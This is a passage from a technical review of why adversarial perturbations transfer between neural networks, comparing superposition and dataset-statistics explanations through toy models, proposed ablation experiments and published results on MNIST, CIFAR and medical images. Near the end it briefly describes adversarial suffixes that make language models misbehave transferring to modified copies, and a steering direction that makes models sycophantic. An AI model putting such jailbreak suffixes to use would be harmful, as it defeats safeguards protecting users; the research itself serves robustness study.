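In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features adversarial training removes from a small network. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 weak, to represent robust and non-robust patterns. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels, including two at which ordinary training kept every feature. This suggests that non-robust patterns and superposition may be partly two descriptions of the same weakness. But the set-up made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak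 ones and the loss was squared error, so losing a strong feature added about 900 times as much error as losing a weak one. The network was also trained to reconstruct its inputs, so there were no labels for a pattern to predict.

None of these experiments tests transfer. Gorton and Lewis list transfer among the phenomena that superposition might explain, but they did not try one network's perturbations on another.

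### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues tested transfer on an artificial task. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and each number is usually zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest total, so the researchers can recalculate it after any perturbation. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class.

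The network has two linear layers:

$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h$$

The first compresses the input x into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the second computes a score for each class. Row c of W_d, written w_c, is the direction along which the network measures evidence for class c. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate and stored the evidence for each class along roughly the same direction they used to measure it.

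Proposition 1 gives the best perturbation of a fixed L2 size for raising the score of class k relative to that of class j:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

A perturbation δ moves h by W_eδ, so it changes the margin z_k − z_j by (w_k − w_j)·W_eδ. This equals δ·W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), which is largest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

If the model stores evidence for a third class along v, the best attack changes that evidence in proportion to v·(w_k − w_j). This product is zero when all the class directions are at right angles to each other, so the attack changes only the evidence for j and k. Under superposition, the best attack usually changes the evidence for unrelated classes too.

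The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector in Proposition 1. Their average cosine similarity to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. The match is only weak evidence for superposition, because PGD follows a gradient, and in any linear network the gradient of the margin is the vector in Proposition 1, whether or not the classes overlap. Attacks that do not follow the network's own gradient also found similar directions, but the match was weaker. With 90 classes, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes and 0.55 for one that uses only the network's scores.

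The control experiments are more convincing. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it placed the class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the network's prediction also altered the correct class. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs unchanged.

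### When two networks share an arrangement

Proposition 2 concerns two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation or reflection Q. They have the same best attacks, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix:

$$(Q W_e)^{\top}(Q w_k - Q w_j) = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

The best attack thus depends on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change it. This fits the finding in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that perturbations added directly to an image classifier's hidden activations can fool that classifier as reliably as ordinary attacks do, but fail to transfer. The same direction in activation space represents something different in a rotated network, whereas a change to the input passes through each network's own first layer.

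A small example shows what happens when the arrangements differ by more than a rotation. Each network stores four classes, with one input per class, in two dimensions, and measures each class along the direction in which it stores that class.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Model B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

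Model B swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4. No rotation or reflection turns one model's arrangement into the other's, because class 1 is opposite class 3 in model A and opposite class 4 in model B.

To attack A from class 1 to class 2, take w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Its dot products with A's four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the best perturbation is ε(−1, 1, 1, −1). It weakens the evidence for class 1 and strengthens the evidence for class 2. It also strengthens class 3, which counts against class 1 in this model, and weakens class 4, which counts against class 2. All four changes help the attacker, and the margin moves by

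$$\varepsilon(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4\varepsilon$$

In B, the dot products are −1, 1, −1 and 1. The changes to classes 3 and 4 now work against the attacker, and the margin moves by

$$\varepsilon(1 + 1 - 1 - 1) = 0$$

Suppose the input is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and ε is 0.1. The perturbed input is (0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0), so class 1 still has the most evidence and remains the correct class.

| Model | Class 1 score, before and after | Class 2 score, before and after | Answer after the attack |
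|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | Class 2 (wrong) |
| B | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4 | Class 1 |
| Four dimensions, no superposition | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6 | Class 1 |

Correlations in the data can make one arrangement better than the other. If evidence for classes 1 and 3 often appears together, the two cancel in A but not in B, where they are at right angles. If the inputs are independent and all the classes are equally common, the data give no reason to prefer either model.

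Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea with three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, they paired up classes so that an input for one class became active together with an input for its partner. In the third, they placed the classes in a ring and made neighbours likely to be active together, an arrangement they call global correlation. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that started from different random weights.

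| Inputs | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer rises with the similarity between two networks, as the internal-feature view predicts. Each network has a cosine for every pair of class directions, and the similarity is the correlation between the two networks' cosines. The ranges cover three sizes of network.

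However, the task cannot show whether a shared arrangement of directions matters apart from the shared function that comes with it, because in a linear network the arrangement largely determines the function. Two networks that differ only by the rotation in Proposition 2 compute the same function, so under either explanation, every attack that works on one also works on the other.

The 5% result also makes the internal-feature view more precise. The networks trained on uncorrelated inputs all had to represent the same classes, just as models A and B do, so in that sense they had the same internal features. Yet attacks rarely transferred between them. If this mechanism is right, transfer requires networks to arrange their features alike, which is a stronger condition than universality, so a failure to transfer would be weak evidence against universality.

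A similar problem affects direct comparisons of networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an analysis in which common similarity measures depend on how the features overlap. Two networks with identical features can score as less similar than two networks that share only some of their features.

### Image classifiers

To look for the same mechanism in images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. The weights again give the directions w_c. For an attack from class s to class t, the products w_c·(w_t − w_s) predict the side effects on the score of every other class c. They compared these predictions with how strongly the actual perturbation pushed each of those scores. In one case, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car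 also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

These are the CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel value:

| Dimensions before the class scores | Correlation of predicted and actual profiles | Average overlap of class directions | Agreement in overlaps between training runs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 11.5% |
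| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 13.8% |

The correlation fell as the layer widened and the classes overlapped less, as predicted. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, where the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33, and in MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, where it fell from 0.70 to 0.15. When the researchers left out the narrow layer and strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the activations occupied fewer dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so the narrow layer was not essential.

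Part of the high correlation may come from the measurement itself. The activations have only two dimensions, and all ten scores depend linearly on them, so any perturbation that moves the activations roughly towards the target class will have side effects close to the predicted ones.

The last column is harder to reconcile with a large role for interference in the final layer. Between the narrowest and widest layers, the average overlap fell by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose much more over the same range, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to argue that narrow layers do not make networks fragile merely by reducing their capacity. But the small gain under attack also implies that most of the vulnerability in these networks has a cause other than overlap among the final class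 directions. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, but the main experiments did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and accept that other causes exist.

The result most relevant to transfer is that networks that started from different random weights arrived at similar patterns of overlap, with "cat" closer to "dog", for example. In the artificial task, attacks transferred between networks whose patterns of overlap were similar. But Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in that task, and did not test, in their main image experiments or their appendices, whether a perturbation made for one image classifier fools another.

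The agreement can also disappear. When the researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on more than 14 million images, the class directions were about equally spaced and their order varied at random between runs. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange the classes similarly because they confuse the same ones, whereas the fine-tuned networks made almost no mistakes. If the arrangement of the final layer determines transfer, attacks should transfer less well between the fine-tuned networks than between those trained only on CIFAR-10. Testing this would be useful, but the fine-tuned networks also share early layers inherited from pretraining, which could help attacks transfer anyway.

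Some evidence of shared interference comes from outside image classification. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found unrelated features that interfere with each other in two small language models. Interventions based on these features also shifted the outputs of much larger models.

### The correlations are dataset statistics too

One objection is that these results support the dataset-statistics view, because correlations among the inputs determine how networks arrange their features in the artificial task, and those correlations are dataset statistics.

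Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, strengthen this objection. They trained autoencoders to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and they found the same circle by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the data alone. For a purely linear autoencoder, the dot products between feature directions are exactly those of the projection onto the data's principal components, so one can calculate the whole pattern of interference without training a network.

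However, Prieto and colleagues also found cases where the arrangement depended on the network. They trained autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, both linear and ReLU autoencoders arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, the ReLU autoencoder arranged them in opposite pairs, while the linear one kept the circle. The network's width and the ReLU changed which features interfered, even though the data were the same.

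The 5% transfer rate is the most direct reply to the objection. The networks trained on uncorrelated inputs had the same data distribution, and so the same dataset statistics. They also had the same architecture and training method, but different random starting weights. If shared statistics were enough for transfer, attacks should have transferred between these networks too. Models A and B illustrate why attacks can fail to transfer. When classes 3 and 4 are interchangeable in the data, which of them ends up opposite class 1 is random, and the best attack depends on which one does.

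This shows that shared statistics are not sufficient for transfer, but it does not refute the more careful version of the dataset-statistics view, which already requires the two models to use predictive patterns in a similar way. Its supporters can point out that A separates class 2 from class 1 by x₂ − x₁ + x₃ − x₄, and B by x₂ − x₁ − x₃ + x₄. Both are functions of the input that predict the label, so the models have learned different patterns from the same data. This description is accurate, but nobody could tell from the data alone which pattern a given network would learn.

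Photographs also differ from uncorrelated inputs because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and some classes look much more alike than others. The agreement between training runs on CIFAR-10 suggests that such regularities usually lead networks to the same arrangement. If so, both explanations predict transfer between ordinary image classifiers.

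## What observation would separate the two explanations

Choosing between the two explanations requires a case where they predict different results. More examples of attacks transferring between ordinary image classifiers will not help if both explanations predict that transfer. Whether a distinguishing case exists depends on how one reads the explanations, because on some readings they do not compete.

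### Three readings

If "feature" means a predictive pattern in both explanations, a network has a feature whenever its output depends on that pattern in the input. Two networks then share features when they exploit the same patterns in the data, so the explanations are the same and no experiment could favour one over the other. Part of the debate uses the word this way. A critic suggested that networks trained on another network's adversarial images were merely being distilled from it, or trained to imitate it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that if this means the new network comes to use the same features as the old one, it is "precisely our hypothesis too".

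On another reading, the explanations describe successive steps of one process. The data shape the internal features, and the internal features cause transfer. Stevinson and colleagues propose a chain of this kind, and they present superposition as a complement to explanations based on the data. Both sides would then be right about different steps. One can still test this reading, because it implies that the data affect transfer only by way of the internal features. If A is the way two networks arrange their features and D is the data they learned from, then

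$$P(\text{transfer} \mid A, D) = P(\text{transfer} \mid A)$$

If shared internal features explain transfer, then once we know how two networks arrange their features, also knowing their training data should not help us predict whether attacks transfer between them. The results from the artificial task fit this prediction, since networks trained on the same data rarely shared attacks when their arrangements differed.

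Another possible explanation is that transfer depends only on the input-output functions the networks compute. As with the rotated network described earlier, if two networks compute the same function, any attack on the input that works against one also works against the other, even if their internals differ.

For such a pair, internal alignment matters only if the attacker changes the hidden activations directly, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* calculates how much. If the hidden layers have H dimensions and differ by a random rotation, the most damaging change to one network's activations shifts the other network's output, on average, by only about √(2/(πH)) times as much as it shifts the first's. Half the time, that shift is in the wrong direction for the attacker. For the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, which has 512 dimensions, the factor is about 3.5%.

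Separately trained networks do not compute exactly the same function, however, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* acknowledges that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Their functions must still be similar enough on perturbed inputs for one network's perturbations to fool another. Shared internal features and shared dataset statistics are competing candidate explanations for that similarity.

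### Statistics on the data, attacks off it

A dataset statistic is an average over inputs drawn from the data distribution, and most adversarially perturbed images are not inputs of that kind. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier studies that used geometric arguments or experiments to show that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, the comparatively low-dimensional surface in pixel space on which natural images lie. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to leave it too.

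This leaves a gap in the dataset-statistics explanation. Two models can agree on every input that the distribution produces and still disagree once an attacker has moved an input off the data. Suppose that the data consist of just two points, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Two models predict the label from the sign of

$$f(x) = x_1 + 50x_2, \qquad g(x) = x_1 - 50x_2$$

| Input | f | g |
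|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −0.0201) | −0.005 | 2.005 |
| (1, 0.0201) | 2.005 | −0.005 |

The two models are equally accurate and equally fragile. Moving (1, 0) by −0.0201 in the second coordinate flips f's prediction but increases g's confidence in the correct answer. The smallest perturbations that fool one model never fool the other, even though every statistic of the data is the same for both.

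This does not contradict the theorem of Charles and colleagues that all linear classifiers which fit the same data share an adversarial direction. Here that direction is the first coordinate, and moving the point (1, 0) along it lowers both scores. But the attacker has to move the point by more than 1, about fifty times as far as the move that flips f.

Something besides the statistics must therefore determine what the models do off the data, and in this example it is the starting point of training. The second coordinate is always zero in the data, so the gradient for its weight is also zero and training never changes that weight. If the weight starts at zero in both models, neither is fragile. If a common rule starts it at 50, both become fragile in the same direction, and all their attacks transfer even though the second coordinate has nothing to do with the label. If it starts at 50 or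 −50 at random, attacks transfer between about half of all pairs of models.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that something similar happens in small neural networks. Their inputs have d dimensions, but the data never vary in ℓ of them. The networks have m hidden neurons, and only the first layer learns. Training never changes the part of a neuron's weights that lies in the unused directions, so that part stays random. An attacker can add up these leftover weights, with signs that depend on which class each neuron supports, and get a perturbation that flips the network's answer. If N(x) is the network's output and k is the number of active neurons that support the other class, its size is at most

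$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k}\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

The result requires ℓ to be considerably larger than m. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the networks more robust.

Melamed and colleagues study vulnerability, but their construction also bears on transfer. Two networks that start from independent random weights have independent leftovers, and random directions in a space of ℓ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√ℓ. A perturbation built from one network's leftovers should therefore have little effect on another network trained on exactly the same data.

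Real images vary little in most directions. Melamed and colleagues find that 98 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images account for 90% of their variance, and 216 account for 95%. But the remaining dimensions still contain some variation. A defender of the dataset-statistics view can therefore reply that a predictive pattern has to vary with the label, so the data must contain some information about it, however faint.

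The two-Gaussian example from earlier shows how strong this reply can be. Moving the centre of the positive class by 0.2 against the weights (1, 40) takes it from (1, 0.1) to about (1, −0.1). That point is about two standard deviations from the centre of the negative class, and more than 99% of points drawn there from the distribution would be negative. Any classifier that is accurate in that region will misclassify the perturbed input, however it works internally. Shared statistics therefore do imply transfer when the perturbed input lands among natural inputs of another class.

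Ordinary image classifiers seem to have both kinds of weakness. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained eleven ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. He modified PGD so that each step pushed one network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct class. To measure transfer, he counted how often the perturbations produced the chosen class on a newly trained ResNet18 not used in the attack.

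| Attack | Fools the source | Fools the new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Modified attack, L∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Modified attack, L2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The source network had many weaknesses of its own, even though all the networks had learned from the same images and so shared the same dataset statistics. But Nakkiran needed a special objective to find them. Ordinary PGD mostly found weaknesses that the new network shared, and the off-data argument does not explain why.

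### What counts as a non-robust pattern

The same gap affects the definition of a non-robust pattern. Nakkiran calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition "vacuous" because every distribution has non-robust patterns under it. For every robust pattern, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the two-point example, x₁ is robust, and x₁ + 50x₂ is non-robust but agrees with x₁ on both points.

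Such a pair is easy to build from any robust pattern f. Let f′ equal f on every input that the distribution produces and −f everywhere else. The two have the same correlation with the label, but if an attacker can always reach a point just off the data, the correlation of f′ under attack is negative. Because f and f′ are identical on the data, measurements there cannot show which of the two a network has learned.

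Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework does not necessarily capture non-robust features as people intuitively think of them. They say it is adequate for describing and predicting their experiments, but that the results support a stronger claim than the definitions can express. They leave closing this gap to future work. Goh likewise calls finding a definition that excludes artificial mixtures an open problem.

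The line between robust and non-robust patterns may also be less sharp in trained networks than the definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features attacks exploit rely on the same patterns as more robust ones. As evidence, it reports that a classifier trained on images where only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful.

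Nakkiran also describes a task that, he argues, has no non-robust patterns under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, its predictions changed on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The fragility came from overfitting, and Engstrom and colleagues accept the example as a "bug".

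Transfer is inconclusive about whether adversarial perturbations exploit useful features of the data or bugs in the models, though it is often cited as evidence for useful features. Perturbations that exploit useful features should transfer, but networks trained for the same task could also pick up the same flaws, and transfer is often unreliable. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that transfer is evidence against bugs, because different hastily written programs would be unlikely to contain the same one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because separately trained networks usually share their data, their training method and often their architecture. In the two-point example, a common starting weight of 50 gives every model the same bug. Transfer is good evidence that the weakness is not a random accident of one training run, but it does not show that the weakness is useful for predicting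 labels.

The dataset-statistics view is testable only if its supporters name the relevant statistic before they measure transfer. Otherwise they can explain any result by saying that two models learned the same non-robust pattern if adversarial examples transfer between them, and different patterns if the examples don't transfer.

### Where the predictions differ

Under that condition, the explanations disagree in two of four possible cases. Two models have the "same internal features" here only if they also arrange those features in the same way, since the artificial task showed that representing the same properties is not enough.

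| Dataset statistics | Internal features | Dataset-statistics prediction | Internal-feature prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Transfer | Transfer |
| Same | Different | Transfer, if training favours the same patterns | Little transfer |
| Different | Same | Little transfer | Transfer |
| Different | Different | Little transfer | Little transfer |

Classifying an experiment by what it varies takes some care. Training one network on each half of a dataset barely varies the statistics, because the two halves have nearly identical statistics even though they share no images. Different collections of photographs also share many regularities, such as edges and the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so experiments with different datasets vary the statistics only partly. Experiments that deliberately alter representations may also change which patterns a network uses.

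If adversarial examples transferred between models that shared neither dataset statistics nor internal features, that would count against both explanations. The architecture alone might cause a common weakness, or the researchers might have overlooked some similarity.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

The most direct way to vary the internal features is to train a new target on the source's data with a penalty that pushes its activations away from the source's. Attacks should still transfer to this target if shared statistics are enough, but transfer should fall sharply if shared internal features are necessary. The altered target must be as accurate as an ordinary one and as easy to fool with attacks computed directly on it, because a network that resists all attacks will also resist transferred ones.

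Even then, a fall in transfer would be ambiguous, because the penalty might have led the target to rely on different predictive patterns. To test for this, researchers could plant a statistic, such as a faint stripe in most images of one class, and check that the altered target still uses it. If the target still uses the stripe but the source's perturbations no longer fool it, sharing that statistic was not enough for transfer.

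The reverse experiment holds the internal features fixed and varies the data. One could copy the source's hidden layers into the target, freeze them, and train only a new output layer on data in which other patterns predict the labels. Attacks should still transfer if shared internal features explain transfer, but if shared dataset statistics explain it, they should fail to the extent that the predictive patterns differ. However, the copied layers still reflect the source's training data. High transfer would show that shared internal features can be sufficient, but not that separately trained networks have them.

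A third experiment leaves the data and the source alone and removes internal features from a finished target. It would go as follows:

1. Compute perturbations on the source and keep those that fool it.
2. Match the internal features of the source and target, using only unperturbed images.
3. Remove a set of matched features from the target. If a feature has direction v, of length 1, and activation a, this means replacing the layer's activations h with h − av.
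4. Measure the transfer rate again, counting only images that the altered target still classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.
5. Restore the target and repeat the procedure with unmatched features of equal importance, for example ones whose removal costs the same accuracy.

If transfer depends on shared internal features, removing features that match between the models should reduce transfer more than removing unmatched ones. Removing features in sets is better than removing them one at a time, because losing one feature out of thousands may barely affect a network.

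Matched features may also compute the predictive patterns that both networks use, so either explanation could account for a larger effect from removing them. A further control would test a pattern that both networks use but represent differently. Suppose both rely on fur and whiskers in ordinary images. The target's direction for fur matches one in the source, but the target represents whiskers across several directions that have no match in the source. Removing the whisker directions should reduce transfer about as much as removing the fur direction if only shared patterns matter, but should have little effect if shared internal features matter.

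The following numbers are invented:

| Removed from the target | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Transfer if internal features matter | Transfer if only predictive patterns matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Matched features | 93% | 35% | 35% |
| Unmatched features of equal importance | 93% | 57% | 57% |
| Unmatched features for a shared pattern | 93% | 57% | 35% |

With about 1,000 perturbations, the difference between two of these transfer rates would typically vary by about two percentage points by chance, so a gap of 22 points would be easy to detect. Only the last row separates the explanations. If removing matched features reduced transfer no more than removing ordinary unmatched ones, that would count against the internal-feature view, provided the matching was reliable.

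### How well current tools can match features

Matching features between networks is the hardest part of the removal experiment. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder on each network and look for similar entries in the two dictionaries. But the dictionaries differ even when both autoencoders are trained on the same network. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained multiple autoencoders on each of several language models, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In the five most affected models, 47% to 63% of all features were shared, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important ones were.

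Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much a language model's error rose when they set it to zero, which is close to what the removal experiment requires. The low figure comes from a few enormous activations that put most of the variance along one direction. Each autoencoder reconstructs this direction from a different set of partly aligned features, whose errors in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and raises the model's error a lot. In the removal experiment, these artefacts would look like important features without a match, so they could end up in the control group.

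A fairly simple remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this, the share of matching features among the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of features matched. A feature can therefore lack a match because of the autoencoder, even if the networks do not differ.

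*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and trains one dictionary on three vision models at once, DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The autoencoder encodes one model's activations and is trained to reconstruct all three models' activations from that encoding. More than 1,000 of its 6,144 features were active about equally often in all three models. But only 23% to 38% of its features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in dictionaries trained on each model separately, so which features count as shared depends heavily on the method.

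Thasarathan and colleagues also found that features often active in all three models at once tended to contribute most to the reconstructions. If important features tend to be shared, few unmatched features may be important enough to serve as controls.

Crosscoders, a closely related tool, learn one set of features for two or more models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use them on models with different architectures, including the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, translated it through the shared features, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. This is better evidence of a match than correlated activity because it shows that the matched directions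 have similar effects.

Standard crosscoders are biased towards finding shared features, since training rewards features that help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced this bias by reserving some features for each model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, their version found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also usually produced more false alarms. In real models, nobody knows which features are shared, so they had to rely on indirect checks. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a penalty used in some crosscoders can cause the opposite error, making shared features look specific to one model.

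Both kinds of error would make a real effect look smaller in the removal experiment. In the invented example, removing matched features lowers transfer by 25 points and removing ordinary unmatched ones lowers it by 3. If 30% of the features in each group belonged in the other, and the effects added up, transfer would drop by about 18 and 10 points instead. The gap would shrink from 22 points to 9, and worse matching could make it disappear.

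It is unclear whether anyone has run the removal experiment. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related one on Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers computed adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a prompt to make a model misbehave, on the original models and tried them on copies with a sparse autoencoder inserted. The suffixes worked less often when the autoencoder allowed fewer features to be active at once. This shows that altering the target's activations can block transferred attacks. But an autoencoder discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, whether or not the source has a matching feature, so the result does not show that losing shared features blocked the attacks.

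## Transfer between models trained on disjoint or different datasets

Changing the training data is easier than matching internal features, and researchers have tried it since the early work on adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint sets of 30,000.

### Two halves of one dataset

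The researchers trained three small fully connected networks, A and B on one half of the images and C on the other. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. For each test image, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled one network, then gave the perturbed image to the other two. They repeated the test with enlarged perturbations. They measured perturbation size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1.

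| Perturbation computed on | Size | Errors by A (first half) | Errors by B (first half) | Errors by C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
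| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A's enlarged perturbations fooled C 43% of the time. If A's weaknesses came only from memorising its own training images, its perturbations should have affected C no more than random noise did, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

Transfer between models trained on disjoint halves of MNIST does not rule out shared statistics as the explanation, because both halves come from the same distribution. Each half has about 3,000 images of each digit, so the average brightness of a given pixel across the 3s, for example, will typically differ between the halves by no more than about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any explanation based on both models fitting the same statistics, including the linear one described earlier, predicts some transfer between them.

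The split still made a large difference. Enlarged perturbations fooled the other network 96% to 98% of the time when both networks were trained on the same half of the data, but only 22% to 50% of the time when they were trained on different halves. Network design cannot explain the drop, since A and C had the same design but different training halves, while A and B had different designs but the same half. Part of each perturbation must therefore depend on something specific to the training sample.

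The two-Gaussian example suggests what this might be. Suppose it has a third coordinate that is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 0.001. If we estimate the best weights from 3,000 images, the estimated class means will by chance be off by about 0.001/√3000 in that coordinate. Dividing by the variance, 0.000001, turns this error into a weight of about 18, nearly half the weight of the useful second coordinate. The sign of this weight is random, so it would match between two networks trained on separate halves only half the time.

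### Shared images, shared classes and shared pretraining

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the overlap between training sets from none to complete, kept the size of each set fixed, and measured how much perturbations lowered the target's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each, the drop grew with the share of training images the two models had in common (correlations of 0.81 and 0.82). The correlation was only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, and it was −0.43 on CIFAR-10.

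If only the distribution's statistics mattered, sharing the actual images should make little difference. It did make a difference on CIFAR-100, perhaps because of overfitting. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and Richards and colleagues trained for 200 passes through it, compared with 20 through CIFAR-10. They offer no theory of the pattern. Their perturbations were also very large, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, which is almost a third of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to ordinary image corruption.

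The effect of sharing classes was just as irregular. Transfer increased with the number of shared classes on three of the datasets but decreased on CIFAR-100. When the researchers changed the attack to ignore a random selection of the source model's classes at each step, the number of shared classes had almost no effect. The ordinary attack probably exploited distinctions that mattered only for the source model's own labels.

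*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) provides more realistic evidence. It describes networks trained on eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue, with each collection split so that no patient appeared in both halves. The measure is AUC, the chance that a network ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Images | No attack | Source trained on the target's patients | Source trained on other patients |
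|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

These figures are for networks of the same architecture that started from random weights. As on MNIST, training the networks on separate data weakened the attacks but did not stop them. Shuffling the perturbation's pixel values, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, barely lowered the AUC.

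Medical networks often start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and this pretraining strongly affected transfer. For eye photographs, with both networks trained on the same patients, attacks between two pretrained networks of the same architecture lowered the AUC to 0.00, completely reversing the ranking. When only the target was pretrained, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.80. Identical starting weights cannot fully explain this, because pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures. Pretraining increased transfer less on X-rays and reduced it on tissue images.

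A test with disjoint data can therefore include a large hidden overlap. In another test, on eye photographs, the target model was trained on a small set of patients and the source model on entirely different patients. When both models were pretrained, attacks still lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. Both explanations of transfer fit this result, because pretraining gives models both a common dataset and common internal features.

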